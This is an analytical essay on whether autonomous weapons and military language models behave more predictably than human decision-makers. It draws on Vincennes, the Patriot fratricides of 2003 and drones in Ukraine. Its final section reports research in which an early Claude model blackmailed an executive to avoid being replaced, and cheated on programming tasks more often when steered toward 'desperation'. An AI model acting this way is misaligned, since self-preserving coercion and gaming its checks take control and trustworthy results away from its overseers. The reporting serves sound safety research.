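The shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655 is better evidence about targeting, because a crew under stress misidentified an aircraft. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. The crew knew that F-14 fighters had been flying from there. A sailor reported an identification signal that suggested a military aircraft, and others came to treat the approaching plane as an F-14.

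The ship's recordings show that the plane was climbing, as an airliner would on that route, but men in the control room reported that it was descending towards them. About seven minutes after take-off, the captain fired two missiles, which killed all 290 people on board. The Navy's investigators thought that stress and scenario fulfilment had probably distorted how the crew read their screens. Arkin calls this only part of the cause. The crew was also short of time, working from a confusing display and fighting a gun battle.

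A second American ship, the frigate USS Sides, was tracking the same aircraft, and her captain judged that it was no threat. Two experienced officers therefore reached opposite conclusions about the same aircraft, which is the kind of variation the first premise describes.

Software would not have panicked, but it would have held fire only if someone had written a better rule in advance. The cruiser's computer had the correct altitude, so software that gave enough weight to a steady climb might have waited. But the computer had not identified the aircraft as an airliner. If engineers had programmed it to attack any unidentified aircraft that came from Bandar Abbas, kept closing and did not answer radio warnings, it would have fired too. The airliner met all of those conditions, in part because most of the warnings went out on a military frequency that it could not receive.

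### Emotion as a restraint

Opponents of autonomous weapons reply that emotion prevents killings as well as causing them. Wilson (2025), in *AI, war and (in)humanity*, calls emotions "an important check on violence" because they promote empathy and caution when the rules are hard to apply. She admits that they can also lead to revenge killings. She argues from what good judgement needs, and doesn't try to measure how often emotion restrains violence or inflames it.

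The best-known example is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer on duty in an early-warning bunker outside Moscow on the night of 26 September 1983. The satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm. He later spoke of a gut feeling, but he also didn't believe the Americans would start a nuclear war with five missiles, he distrusted the new satellite system, and ground radar showed nothing. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight on high clouds for launches.

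Petrov could not have launched anything himself, and officers above him might also have doubted the alarm. But an automatic link would have passed on the warning as genuine, and another officer might have done the same. To the system's designers, his decision was an unpredictable departure from how it was meant to work.

Petrov and the Vincennes crew both departed from what a machine was showing them, but only Petrov was right to. This makes the comparison uncomfortable for both sides. We also remember Petrov because his hunch turned out well. On another night, an equally independent officer might have convinced himself that a false alarm was real after the computer had correctly dismissed it.

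Reluctance to kill is a more ordinary restraint, and Arkin himself gives some of the evidence for it. He cites the American army historian S. L. A. Marshall, who claimed that only 15% of the infantrymen he had asked about had fired at the enemy in an engagement, although 80% had had the chance. He also cites a study of the Korean War in which half the pilots of one type of fighter never fired their guns. Arkin lists both as human failings, but people who think war ought to be difficult for those who fight it might see this reluctance as a virtue.

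Marshall's figure is weak evidence either way. Historians have found little sign that he collected the data systematically, and a soldier may hold his fire because he is terrified or can't see a target. Even if the figure were right, it would not show whether soldiers hesitate more before shooting civilians.

Distance might weaken the reluctance. Arkin worries that operators who kill from the other side of the world go numb to it. But James Johnson, writing for the European Leadership Network, says that drone pilots often form deep emotional bonds with the people they watch, and that many suffer lasting mental health problems. He thinks arguments against autonomous weapons based on the absence of emotion oversimplify how emotion works. *Combat exposure and behavioral health in U.S. Army Special Forces* also found more mental health disorders among soldiers who had killed an enemy combatant,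 though other studies disagree. Killing troubles many people afterwards, but these findings don't establish whether the prospect of that trouble stops them beforehand.

Some soldiers refuse outright to obey orders to kill. On 29 October 1956, the first day of Israel's invasion of Sinai, a border police commander ordered his men to shoot Arab villagers who broke a curfew. Many villagers were at work and didn't know about it. At Kafr Qasim, the police shot and killed nearly fifty people as they came home. In most neighbouring villages, officers with the same order let the latecomers through. An Israeli court later ruled that the order was so plainly unlawful that the men had a duty to disobey it.

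If every officer had been equally obedient, the killing at Kafr Qasim would have happened in other villages too, and the force would have been more predictable but much worse. A commander who wants a massacre needs enough people to carry it out, and some of those he asks may refuse, warn the victims or testify. He would need far fewer people to agree if he had autonomous weapons.

But Kafr Qasim also supports the standard reply to arguments from mercy, that people show it unevenly. Whether a villager lived depended on which officer was on his road. The psychologist Paul Bloom argues in *Against Empathy* (2016) that we feel most for those who are close to us or like us, and in war civilians are often neither. In the figures Arkin takes from MHAT-IV, only 47% of soldiers and 38% of Marines agreed that civilians should be treated with dignity and respect. Seventeen percent thought all civilians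 should be treated as insurgents, so an Iraqi family at a checkpoint could not know how the soldiers there viewed them.

Engineers could make a weapon's restraint more consistent by programming it to hold fire whenever its confidence is too low. The same 80% threshold would then apply to every driver at the checkpoint. This would be a real improvement in the cases the engineers had anticipated. But the officers outside Kafr Qasim decided that a perfectly clear order was wrong, and a rule for handling uncertainty would not make a weapon do that.

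### Disagreement among calm people

Even people who are rested, safe and in a good mood may disagree about how many civilian deaths a target is worth, because the rule of proportionality gives no number and there is no correct answer to check against.

In *Unreliable Protection* (2020), Daniel Statman, Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues tested how widely people differ on how much harm to civilians is legitimate in war. According to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*, they questioned 289 academic experts on the law and ethics of war from 11 countries, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 American citizens. Everyone read and answered questions about the same two wartime scenarios.

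The experts did not agree with one another, and neither did the officers. Israeli officers accepted fewer civilian casualties than American officers. Americans and non-Americans also differed in how much they agreed among themselves, both in universities and in the military. Sulitzeanu-Kenan said the team had hoped experts would reveal how to convert military value into permitted deaths, but "nobody can actually say what this number should be".

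However, experts and officers in the experiment responded well to the facts that ought to matter, while laypeople did not. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine*, Sulitzeanu-Kenan, Kremnitzer and Alon asked 331 lawyers and legal academics about targeted killings and found that their judgements of proportionality also responded to the legally relevant facts.

People can respond sensibly to the facts and still disagree. One officer might accept up to 2 civilian deaths to destroy a rocket launcher and up to 6 to destroy a headquarters, while another might accept up to 10 and 30. Both think a headquarters is worth three times as much as a launcher, and both become more reluctant as the expected deaths rise. Yet even when well rested, they will disagree about every strike on a launcher that is likely to kill between 3 and 10 civilians.

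A follow-up article, *In Bello Proportionality*, concludes that disagreement this wide casts serious doubt on whether experts can give practical guidance. It suggests thinking about proportionality in terms of the character of the person deciding. Amichai Cohen, a legal scholar at the Israel Democracy Institute, would emphasize procedure: how a force checks the facts before an attack and investigates the harm afterwards. Neither approach would make the two officers give the same answer.

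A program could apply the same limit on civilian deaths per launcher destroyed to every strike. This is the clearest case in which software would remove variation, and that variation has nothing to do with emotion. But someone would have to choose the limit, and if the experts can't agree on it, the programmers can't either. If it were set at 10 deaths per launcher, every strike in the war would follow the more permissive officer's judgment.

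An army can also make decisions more consistent without a machine by setting a numerical limit in its orders. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American planners reportedly needed the defence secretary's approval for any strike they expected to kill 30 or more civilians. Officers can still differ over strikes below such a limit, but the most permissive of them cannot approve strikes above it alone.

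### Experts and simple formulas

For judgements that do have a correct answer, psychologists have compared experts with formulas for seventy years, and the formulas have generally done better. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies of predictions such as whether a student would pass a course or a prisoner would reoffend. In nearly all of them, a simple statistical rule did at least as well as trained professionals.

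William Grove and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2000 with 136 studies of health and behaviour. On average, the rules were about 10% more accurate than the experts. Depending on how the researchers counted, the rules were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, and the experts were substantially better in 6% to 16%. In the rest, the two were about equally accurate.

Part of the explanation is noise. In 1970 Lewis Goldberg fitted a formula to the diagnoses of each of 29 clinical psychologists, who had diagnosed 861 patients from the same personality test. Although the formulas contained no knowledge that the psychologists lacked, they tended to be slightly more accurate than the psychologists, because a formula gives the same score the same weight every time.

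Measure accuracy as the correlation between a judgement and the truth, and consistency as the correlation between the expert's judgements and the formula that imitates them. If everything the formula leaves out is noise, then

Accuracy of the formula = accuracy of the expert / consistency of the expert

A formula with an accuracy of 0.5 could replace an expert with an accuracy of 0.4 and a consistency of 0.8. Replacing a perfectly consistent expert in this way would not improve accuracy.

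The assumption matters because some of what the formula leaves out may be knowledge. Meehl's example was a man who goes to the cinema every Friday. A formula will predict that he'll go this week, but anyone who knows he has just broken his leg will predict otherwise. An officer who recognises a farmer's irrigation pipe under a tarpaulin has this sort of knowledge. Experts also see exceptions that don't exist, which is one reason formulas so often predict better than they do.

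The professionals Meehl studied worked on stable problems. Next year's students resemble this year's, thousands of past cases are on file, and the college finds out who passed. An army has less evidence. If it destroys a truck, it may eventually learn what the truck was carrying, but if it lets the truck go, it will probably never find out. Its records therefore contain little about the launchers it missed, and a formula fitted to them would partly reflect which trucks officers had chosen to hit.

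The enemy also tries to make the formula fail. A rocket crew that works out what attracts the drones will change how it carries its launchers, whereas students don't change their school grades to confuse an admissions office. For proportionality, the army can never collect results to check the formula against.

A formula's weaknesses are not a reason to trust an officer's instincts instead. In a joint 2009 article, Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who had long disagreed about expert intuition, agreed that it deserves trust only where the environment is regular and people have the chance to learn from it. War often meets neither condition. An unfamiliar trick can fool both a formula and an experienced officer. The officer has the advantage that she may notice something odd and wait, but nobody has measured how often officers do this.

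The findings should carry over best to military tasks that resemble the ones Meehl studied. A missile skimming the waves towards a warship moves according to physics, and a navy can fire thousands of practice rounds to learn what one looks like, so a formula should be better than a tired sailor at recognising it. Deciding whether a man digging beside a road is burying a bomb is much less like Meehl's tasks, so the findings should carry over less well.

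### Every input pointed the same way

In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ray Ramos (2026) describes leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in the Khowst mountains of Afghanistan in August 2009. Twenty hours into a 27-hour firefight, his men had climbed from 7,000 to 10,000 feet and taken casualties, and smoke was drifting up the ridge. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was tracking the patrol and closing in. His snipers reported movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos gave permission to fire. The platoon hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. One was shot, and the other was hit by a ricochet and nearly lost his eyesight.

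Ramos therefore argues that machines should inform such decisions but never make them. He thinks close combat requires people to infer intent from context, and that more data won't give a computer that ability. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work in simpler surroundings such as the open ocean or structured airspace. But the Vincennes was at sea when its crew misidentified an aircraft in a recognised air corridor, so even those surroundings can be less simple than they look.

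This is an odd case to base the argument on, because the human judgement failed, but it doesn't support the opposite conclusion either. Exhaustion and danger may have affected what the snipers and gunners thought they saw. But the reports agreed by the time they reached Ramos, and even a calm officer would have had the same three reasons to fire.

A machine given only those reports might have been more confident than he was. Suppose it starts with even odds that the enemy is at the spot, and each report is three times as likely if the enemy is there as if he isn't. If the reports are independent, the odds become 3 × 3 × 3, or 27 to 1, which is a probability of about 96%. But the men may have been looking for movement because the intercepts had led everyone to expect it. In the extreme case, three reports with one cause provide no more evidence than one report, and the probability is only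 75%. Software that assumed independence would have overstated the case for firing, and would have repeated the error on every ridge where the army used it.

To do better than Ramos, the machine would have needed something he didn't have. He thinks software that combined sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome. The most useful check would have been to compare the target with the positions of his own men. If each Ranger had carried a transmitter, a fairly simple program could have done this and warned Ramos before he gave permission to fire.

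## Why an autonomous weapon can still surprise its user

A program that compares a target with the positions of friendly troops works the same way in the twentieth hour of a firefight as in the first. The second premise of the case for removing people, that machines lack the emotions that make people inconsistent, therefore seems sound for weapons that sense a target and strike it. It does not establish the third premise, that replacing people with machines makes force more predictable, because even a weapon that follows a fixed rule can do things its user did not expect.

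### A fixed rule and an unknown road

Suppose a drone's software contains one rule: attack any truck with a covered load more than four metres long. The rule is simple and involves no randomness, so the drone's commander knows what will trigger an attack. But he doesn't know which trucks that fit the rule will come within the drone's reach, just as a soldier who lays a landmine doesn't know who will step on it.

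A commander who uses an autonomous weapon probably won't know what it will strike, or when and where. The ICRC's position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) concludes that he must therefore judge in advance whether every strike the weapon could make, anywhere in its area and for as long as it is active, would be lawful. He can only do that if the range of possible strikes is small.

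The drone's camera also makes its behavior harder to predict. Suppose the software scores each truck and attacks if the score is above 0.80. If the same truck scores 0.81 from the left and 0.79 from the right, the drone attacks only when it sees the truck from the left. The program always gives the same output for the same input, but a camera in the field almost never records exactly the same image twice. To people on the ground, the drone would seem inconsistent, much like an officer who approves a strike one day and refuses it another.

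An autonomous weapon has no moods, but its behavior can still vary. Its software can react to details that no officer would think relevant, such as the angle of the sun, and its user may not know which details those are.

### Sources of surprise

An autonomous weapon can surprise its user even when its software applies its rule correctly, because the sensor measurements it acts on can be wrong. Dust can hide the red cross on an ambulance, and a truck that has stood in the sun all day can give a heat reading like that of a truck with its engine running. A radar can also report an object that isn't there.

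Software that learns from images poses another risk, because it picks up whatever features separated the targets from everything else in its training data. If most of the launchers in those images stood on mud and most of the pipe trucks on asphalt, it may have learned to recognise mud. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, call this weakness brittleness, meaning that performance often drops rapidly when conditions differ from the training data, even in ways a person would expect not to matter.

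They also describe a less obvious version of this problem. Engineers might train a weapon on landscapes from all over the world, including the tropics, but test it only in temperate Europe. If they keep adjusting it until it does well in Europe, it may get worse in the tropics, and nobody would notice until someone used it there. Their evidence for brittleness comes largely from civilian AI, but armies are unlikely to find the problem easier to avoid. Schwarz and Dorsey, writing in Asia Times, point out that data from armed conflicts is hard to obtain and almost always insufficient for settings that vary so much.

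Unlike mud and sunlight, an enemy deliberately tries to defeat the weapon. The ICRC lists hacking, spoofing (feeding a sensor false signals) and other deception among its reasons for thinking that autonomous weapons are inherently less reliable in war than in peacetime. For example, an enemy who has worked out the four-metre rule can park a truck with a long covered load beside a school. The enemy will have predicted how the drone responds, but its engineers and user will not, even though it works exactly as designed.

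Software updates can make a crew's experience out of date. A crew that has watched a drone for a month knows how one version behaves, but a new version that corrects one mistake may also change how the drone responds to other targets. The ICRC (2026) is particularly concerned about weapons whose software can keep changing through machine learning after activation, since users can't know in advance how these weapons will behave.

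A weapon can also surprise its user because it lacks a software update. On 25 February 1991, an American Patriot air-defence system failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 American soldiers. A small timing error in the Patriot's computer grew while it ran. After about 100 hours, the error had reached a third of a second, in which a Scud travels more than half a kilometre, so the radar searched for the missile in the wrong place. According to *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of how software contributes to military accidents, specialists had already written a correction but had not treated it as urgent because they didn't expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it.

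Finally, automated systems can interfere with one another. *Machine Failing* gives one possible explanation for why the Vincennes' crew believed that Iran Air Flight 655 was descending. The Vincennes and the Sides had each given the airliner its own track number. The Vincennes' computer may have automatically switched to the Sides' number and given the old one to an American aircraft landing on a carrier in the Gulf of Oman. Sailors who asked for an update on the old number would then have received data on a plane that really was descending. Alternatively, the sailors may have mistaken falling distance for falling altitude. If the track-number explanation is right, each computer followed its rules, and the confusion came from the interaction between the two systems.

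Swarms could multiply such effects. When many drones respond to one another, the group may behave in ways that nobody could predict from the rules for a single drone. The ICRC doubts that a commander could anticipate the effects of such a swarm well enough to direct it lawfully.

### The Patriot in 2003

Several of these problems occurred together in the Patriot missile system during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The Patriot can operate in semi-automatic mode, with a human in the loop, or in automatic mode, with a human on the loop.

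Hawley (2017) recounts in *Patriot Wars* that the Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Hawley, a psychologist at the U.S. Army Research Laboratory, had worked on the Patriot for more than 35 years. He thinks the mode suited Safeguard but not the Patriot, which operates in lower, more crowded airspace where mistaken identifications are much more likely.

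In the early hours of 23 March, a British Tornado was returning from Iraq to its base in Kuwait. As it began to descend, its flight profile matched the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Patriot's crew saw a symbol for such a missile coming straight at them. The Patriot sent an electronic "friend or foe" challenge, which friendly aircraft answer automatically, and received no reply. The Patriot's crew had about a minute to decide. They fired, killing the Tornado's two crew members.

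The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) records that the crew had followed their rules of engagement. The board of inquiry found many contributing causes, including these:

- The computer's criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, when the crew only needed to worry about Iraq's.
- The Tornado's equipment for answering the challenge had a fault that its crew didn't know about, probably a loss of power.
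- The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, simpler kind of challenge that all coalition aircraft could answer.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew had a poor picture of the air traffic around them.

The board also thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The board describes the battery as operating "autonomously", meaning apart from its headquarters. The crew made the decision to fire, but a weapon that fired automatically on the same classification would also have shot down the Tornado.

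Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and hit it with a missile, though nobody was hurt. The Patriot's behaviour surprised someone on its own side who wasn't its user.

After the Tornado was lost, commanders put their launchers on standby so that someone would take a second look before the Patriot system could fire. On 2 April the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, and an officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." *Machine Failing* explains that when Patriot radars worked close together and followed the same aircraft, their pulses could produce false missile trajectories, or "ghost tracks".

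The launchers had been put on standby as a precaution, and according to Hawley, the officer who ordered them made ready only meant to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so this routine order caused the first available launcher to fire. As the interceptor neared the place where the false track had led it, its own seeker detected an American F/A-18, and it destroyed the plane and killed the pilot. Hawley doubts that the launch crew knew they had hit an aircraft.

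The exact causes remain somewhat uncertain. Hawley wrote in an earlier report, *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007), that the system had misclassified the F/A-18 itself as a ballistic missile. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, cautioned that investigators often lacked the data to tell exactly what had failed.

Much of this was foreseeable, because operational tests before the war had shown that the Patriot sometimes misclassified what it tracked. But as Hawley reported in 2007, the Army had neither fully corrected the problem in software upgrades nor taught its crews about it. In *Patriot = H.A.L.?* (2004), a television reporter who spent part of the war with a Patriot battery describes crews seeing incoming missiles that did not exist and friendly aircraft that the system had labelled as missiles. An Army briefing covered in Government Executive's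 *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) acknowledged that operators had lost some of their skill at following other air traffic after twelve years of training mainly against ballistic missiles.

The Patriot's record looks much worse when measured per engagement than per friendly flight. American batteries engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles and two friendly aircraft, so 18% of their engagements were against their own side. They stopped eight of the missiles and probably the ninth. Coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights, so the Patriot shot down roughly one friendly aircraft for every 20,000 flights. The 18% is the relevant figure for an operator deciding whether to trust the next alarm. Because friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one, even very rare mistakes could account for a sizeable share of the alarms.

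### Autonomous drones in Ukraine

On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, killing a 19-year-old student and two men. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, reports that Ukrainian experts believe the drone was fully autonomous. They say an operator sent it towards the station and left its software to choose the final target there, perhaps propane tanks.

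The evidence for this is fairly strong. The drone had a camera but no antenna for contacting an operator, and none of the half-dozen drones in its group was transmitting. Its small Nvidia computer stored terrain images for navigation, and the experts say its code listed the kinds of target it could recognise and attack. However, all these findings come from the Ukrainian side, and the wreckage that reporters photographed came from other drones.

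The drone apparently missed its target. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*, it failed to get around a building near the station and exploded there. If so, the people died because of a navigation error, and better recognition of propane tanks would not have saved them. The Russian operators could easily have predicted that attacking a petrol station in a city might kill civilians, even though they probably couldn't have predicted where the drone would explode.

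For other drones, it is often unclear how much the software decides. Russia's V2U, which Ukrainian intelligence considers autonomous, navigates by comparing camera images with stored photographs of the ground, according to International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*. That ability alone doesn't show that the drone chooses what to hit. A Russian Shahed drone that appeared in June 2025 had an AI module, a camera and a radio control system, according to Frontliner's *How Russia's approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine has changed*. The radio control system may have allowed an operator to intervene.

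Ukraine may have used autonomous drones against people earlier, in about mid-2024. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) reports an unconfirmed claim that Ukrainian drones in a "Terminator mode" killed Russian soldiers near Chasiv Yar. According to Meduza, both sides have so far used machine vision on a large scale only to lock on in the last stage of an attack, after an operator has chosen the target.

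None of these accounts gives the share of autonomous drones that hit the wrong target, so we can't tell from them whether the drones make more mistakes than human pilots. Some manufacturers seem unsure of their own products. The Ukrainian company DevDroid makes machine guns that automatically detect and track people. In the BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine*, a man from the company says that it has left out automatic firing because the guns might hit friendly troops, and that it needs more experience to know when the feature would be safe.

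### What testing can show

Statistics gives a rough answer to how much experience is enough. Let p be the probability that a weapon fails in any one trial. If the trials are independent, the probability that all n of them succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. After 3,000 trials without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/3,000, or 0.1%. If the true rate were higher, 3,000 trials would pass without a failure less than one time in twenty. One failure in those trials would raise the bound to about 0.16%.

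This would be an impressive result for many weapons, but it would probably not have revealed the Patriot's problem. If each of the 41,000 coalition flights counts as a trial, the Patriot failed in two of them. At that rate, engineers who tested it with 3,000 friendly flights would have had an 86% chance of seeing no failures. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, they would have needed about 61,000 flights, about 50% more than the coalition flew in the war. Engineers can simulate that many flights cheaply, but only in situations that someone thought to simulate.

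The trials also have to be independent. If engineers film 30 trucks 100 times each, but success depends mostly on which truck it is, the 3,000 recordings count as closer to 30 independent trials, and the bound is about 10%. If the software always gives the same output for the same input, replaying a recording adds no information.

Most importantly, the bound applies only to conditions like those of the tests. Suppose a share s of the targets on the battlefield are unlike anything in the tests, and the weapon fails on them at a rate q. Then

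Overall failure rate = (1 − s) × p + s × q

If a weapon fails in 0.1% of cases like those in its tests (p), 5% of cases in use are unlike them (s), and it fails in 50% of those (q), it fails about 2.6% of the time overall, or 26 times as often as the bound suggested. Tests that leave out those unfamiliar cases don't measure q. An enemy can try to increase both s and q by disguising his trucks, which may take only paint and a different tarpaulin.

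Engineers can respond by hiring people to try to fool the weapon, which is worthwhile but only measures how the weapon copes with the tricks those people invent. The Patriot shows why scripted trials aren't enough. Hawley wrote in 2017 that incidents like those of 2003 still occurred in tests of the system's software upgrades, particularly when events departed from the script and operators faced situations they had not trained for.

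The same mathematics applies to people. An army can't prove with a few hundred exercises that an officer makes mistakes less than 0.1% of the time, and a new trick may fool her too.

### Limits on place, time and target

People who think autonomous weapons can be predictable argue, with good reason, that a user doesn't need to know how a weapon would respond to every possible object if he can control which objects it encounters. Russia and the ICRC both accept that limits on a weapon's task, area and operating time can help users do this.

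The crew of a ship-defence gun such as the American Phalanx doesn't choose each target but has a good idea of what the gun will shoot at. The Phalanx uses radar to detect an incoming missile and can fire without a separate order, because a sailor might have only seconds to react. It responds to fast objects closing on the ship and reaches only a few kilometres, where there are usually few civilians. The crew can also switch off automatic fire when friendly aircraft are due. Defense One (2021) cited the Phalanx as an example of the extremely limited circumstances in which autonomous weapons then existed.

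The ICRC finds similar restrictions on most autonomous weapons in use. Armed forces generally use them only against objects that are military by nature, such as missiles and radars, and usually where civilians are absent or barriers keep them out. People supervise almost all of these weapons in real time and can intervene.

The effect of such limits is easy to estimate. Suppose the truck-hunting drone wrongly attacks 2% of the civilian vehicles it meets. If λ is the number of civilian vehicles it meets per square kilometre per hour, A the area it searches and T the time it spends there, then

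Expected number of mistaken attacks = λ × A × T × 0.02

With a λ of 0.5, the drone would encounter 100 civilian vehicles in a two-hour search of 100 square kilometres and wrongly attack two of them on average. If its commander restricts it to 10 square kilometres and half an hour, it will encounter 2.5 and make about one mistake in every 20 missions. The commander can then be fairly confident that any one mission won't go wrong, even though the software is no better.

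Limiting the drone to a smaller area also makes it miss more targets. If launchers are spread evenly, a drone searching one-fortieth of the area will find only one-fortieth as many. The user can do better if he has good information about where the launchers are, but then he has less need for a weapon that searches.

Limits don't remove every surprise, even at sea. In February 1991, the battleship USS Missouri released chaff, a cloud of metallic strips that confuses radar, to protect itself from an Iraqi missile. The Phalanx on a nearby American frigate, the USS Jarrett, locked on to the chaff and fired, and four rounds hit the Missouri without hurting anyone. Each ship's defences had worked roughly as intended, but nobody had planned for them to interact this way.

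A limit on target type also depends on how well the target profile distinguishes permitted targets from others. The Patriot's rules allowed it to defend itself against anti-radiation missiles but not against aircraft. Its profile for these missiles was so broad that a descending Tornado matched it. Several of the remedies the inquiries proposed were tighter limits. The British board wanted criteria that matched the threat from Iraq, and the Defense Science Board wanted safe corridors for returning aircraft and more operator control.

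The example of ship-defence guns is harder to apply on land. An incoming missile is a military object throughout its flight, whereas a truck may carry a launcher in the morning and pipe in the afternoon. A commander can therefore rely much more on limiting a drone to tanks than on limiting it to "military trucks". The ICRC thinks people are even harder to classify, because a soldier laying down his rifle to surrender can look to a sensor much like one preparing to shoot.

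Armies also have reasons to loosen the limits. The ICRC (2016) noted that some loitering munitions, which circle while they look for a target, already searched wide areas for long periods. By 2025 the ICRC saw a trend towards more types of target and more offensive uses. Radio jamming adds to the pressure to loosen limits, because an operator who loses contact with a drone can't supervise it, so the user has to set every limit before launch.

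If the Ukrainian account is right, operators sent the Zaporizhzhia drone to one petrol station, and its software limited its targets to particular kinds of object it could recognise. The location of the attack was therefore fairly predictable, but the operators had chosen a place where civilians were likely to be.

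## Emotion-like behaviour and inconsistency in language models

The second premise, that machines lack people's sources of variation, is harder to defend for language models than for the Patriot, whose mistakes in 2003 did not come from fear or anger. A language model learns by predicting text, mostly written by people, and some of it describes people losing their tempers and taking desperate gambles. If commanders in those texts act rashly under pressure, a model that imitates them may recommend rash actions when a prompt describes pressure.

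Armed forces mostly want language models for planning. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) lists American programmes such as Thunderforge, a prototype from Scale AI, Microsoft and Anduril that drafts plans and tests them in simulations. If a model's advice varies for no good reason, the decisions of an officer who uses it may vary too.

### The same odds in different words

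In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed prospect theory, which holds that people take more risks when they feel they are losing than when they feel they are ahead. Payne (2025), in *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, tested five language models for the same habit. In one scenario, each model led a country in a border dispute and had three options:

- Negotiate, for a certain gain of 0.5 points of territory.
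- Match the other side's forces, for a 50% chance of 1 point.
- Escalate, for a 25% chance of 2 points.

Each option gains 0.5 points on average, so a leader who cared only about the average would have no reason to prefer one over another. The options differ in risk, with variances of 0, 0.25 and 0.75.

Half the prompts described the crisis as a threat to the country's territory, and half as an opportunity to gain territory. The models chose to match the other side's forces in 75% of answers to the first version but only 32% of answers to the second. In a similar dispute over islands, the figures were 75% and 45%. The models almost never chose to escalate.

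Payne claims in his summary that military scenarios produced far larger effects than civilian ones, but his results are more mixed. He scored the three options 0, 1 and 2 for risk and compared the average scores. In the two most military scenarios, describing a loss raised a model's average score by between 0.23 and 0.64. In a scenario about a sports final, it raised the score by 1.40 to 1.84. In a career-change scenario, the effect reversed, and the models took fewer risks to avoid a loss. The military effect is moderate, and nobody could have predicted its size from the odds alone.

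Equal averages also don't make the options equally sensible. In the sports scenario, the losing team is 15 points behind with two minutes left, so saving half a point is useless. In the other version, the score is tied and a guaranteed half point wins the championship. A good coach would choose differently in the two cases as well.

Payne then removed the stories and gave two of the models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, the bare problem in mathematical notation. They called the options equally good in 396 of 400 answers, whether the problem concerned gains or losses. When he made them pick one, they always took the certain gain. This suggests that the words had caused the shift. However, o3 treated every point as equally valuable in its published workings, which makes indifference the correct answer, while the stories left more room for judgement about what territory was worth. In the military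 scenarios, o3 calculated the options' averages about 85% of the time, but its choices still changed with the wording.

Translation also affected the models' choices. They never chose to escalate in the English version of the border dispute, but they did in about 5% of their answers to the French version.

An officer at the river crossing could tell a language model that her force has lost the east bank or that it has a chance to take it, and both may be true. If the first description leads to bolder advice, the advice depends partly on how she happened to word her request, and another officer with the same facts might get different advice.

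### Patterns of desperation

Research by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, suggests one way human habits could affect a model's choices. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) describes a search for traces of emotion inside Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers listed 171 emotion words and had the model write short stories about characters who felt each one. They then fed the stories back into the model, recorded the activity of its artificial neurons, and identified a characteristic pattern for each emotion.

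These patterns respond to more than emotional language. In one test, a user told the model how much of a painkiller he had taken and asked for advice. As the researchers raised the stated dose to life-threatening levels, the "afraid" pattern grew stronger and the "calm" pattern weaker, even though they changed only the number.

The researchers tested whether the patterns affect behaviour by strengthening or weakening them while the model worked, a technique called steering. In one experiment, the model played an email assistant at a fictional company. It learned from the company's emails that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. An early, unreleased version of the model blackmailed him in 22% of runs. Strengthening the "desperate" pattern raised this to 72%, while strengthening the "calm" pattern lowered it. Steering towards desperation also made the model cheat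 more often on programming tasks that it couldn't solve honestly.

Other emotions had less straightforward effects. A moderate increase in "anger" led to more blackmail, but after a large increase the model told the whole company about the affair and so lost its leverage. Weakening the "nervous" pattern also led to more blackmail. Engineers who tried to remove everything resembling fear from a model might therefore remove a restraint, like the one Wilson argues emotion places on soldiers.

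The size of the effect seems to vary between models. *Gemotions* repeated the blackmail experiment with Google's Gemma 4 31B. The model blackmailed the executive in 86% of runs without steering, 89% with added desperation and 82% with added calm. The high starting rate left little room for desperation to increase blackmail, but calm had plenty of room to reduce it and had only a weak effect. In the smaller Gemma 3 12B, *Steering blackmail through a model's emotional state* found that a "desperate versus calm" signal could increase or decrease blackmail.

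None of this shows that a model feels anything. A model needs some internal representation of desperation to predict what a desperate character will do next, just as it needs one of rain to continue a story about a storm. The same patterns become active when Claude writes about invented characters. Anthropic calls them "functional emotions" because they influence behaviour, and says that they don't show whether the model has experiences. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) examines the weaker claim that the patterns function as emotions, and asks what it would take for them to do what emotions do in living things.

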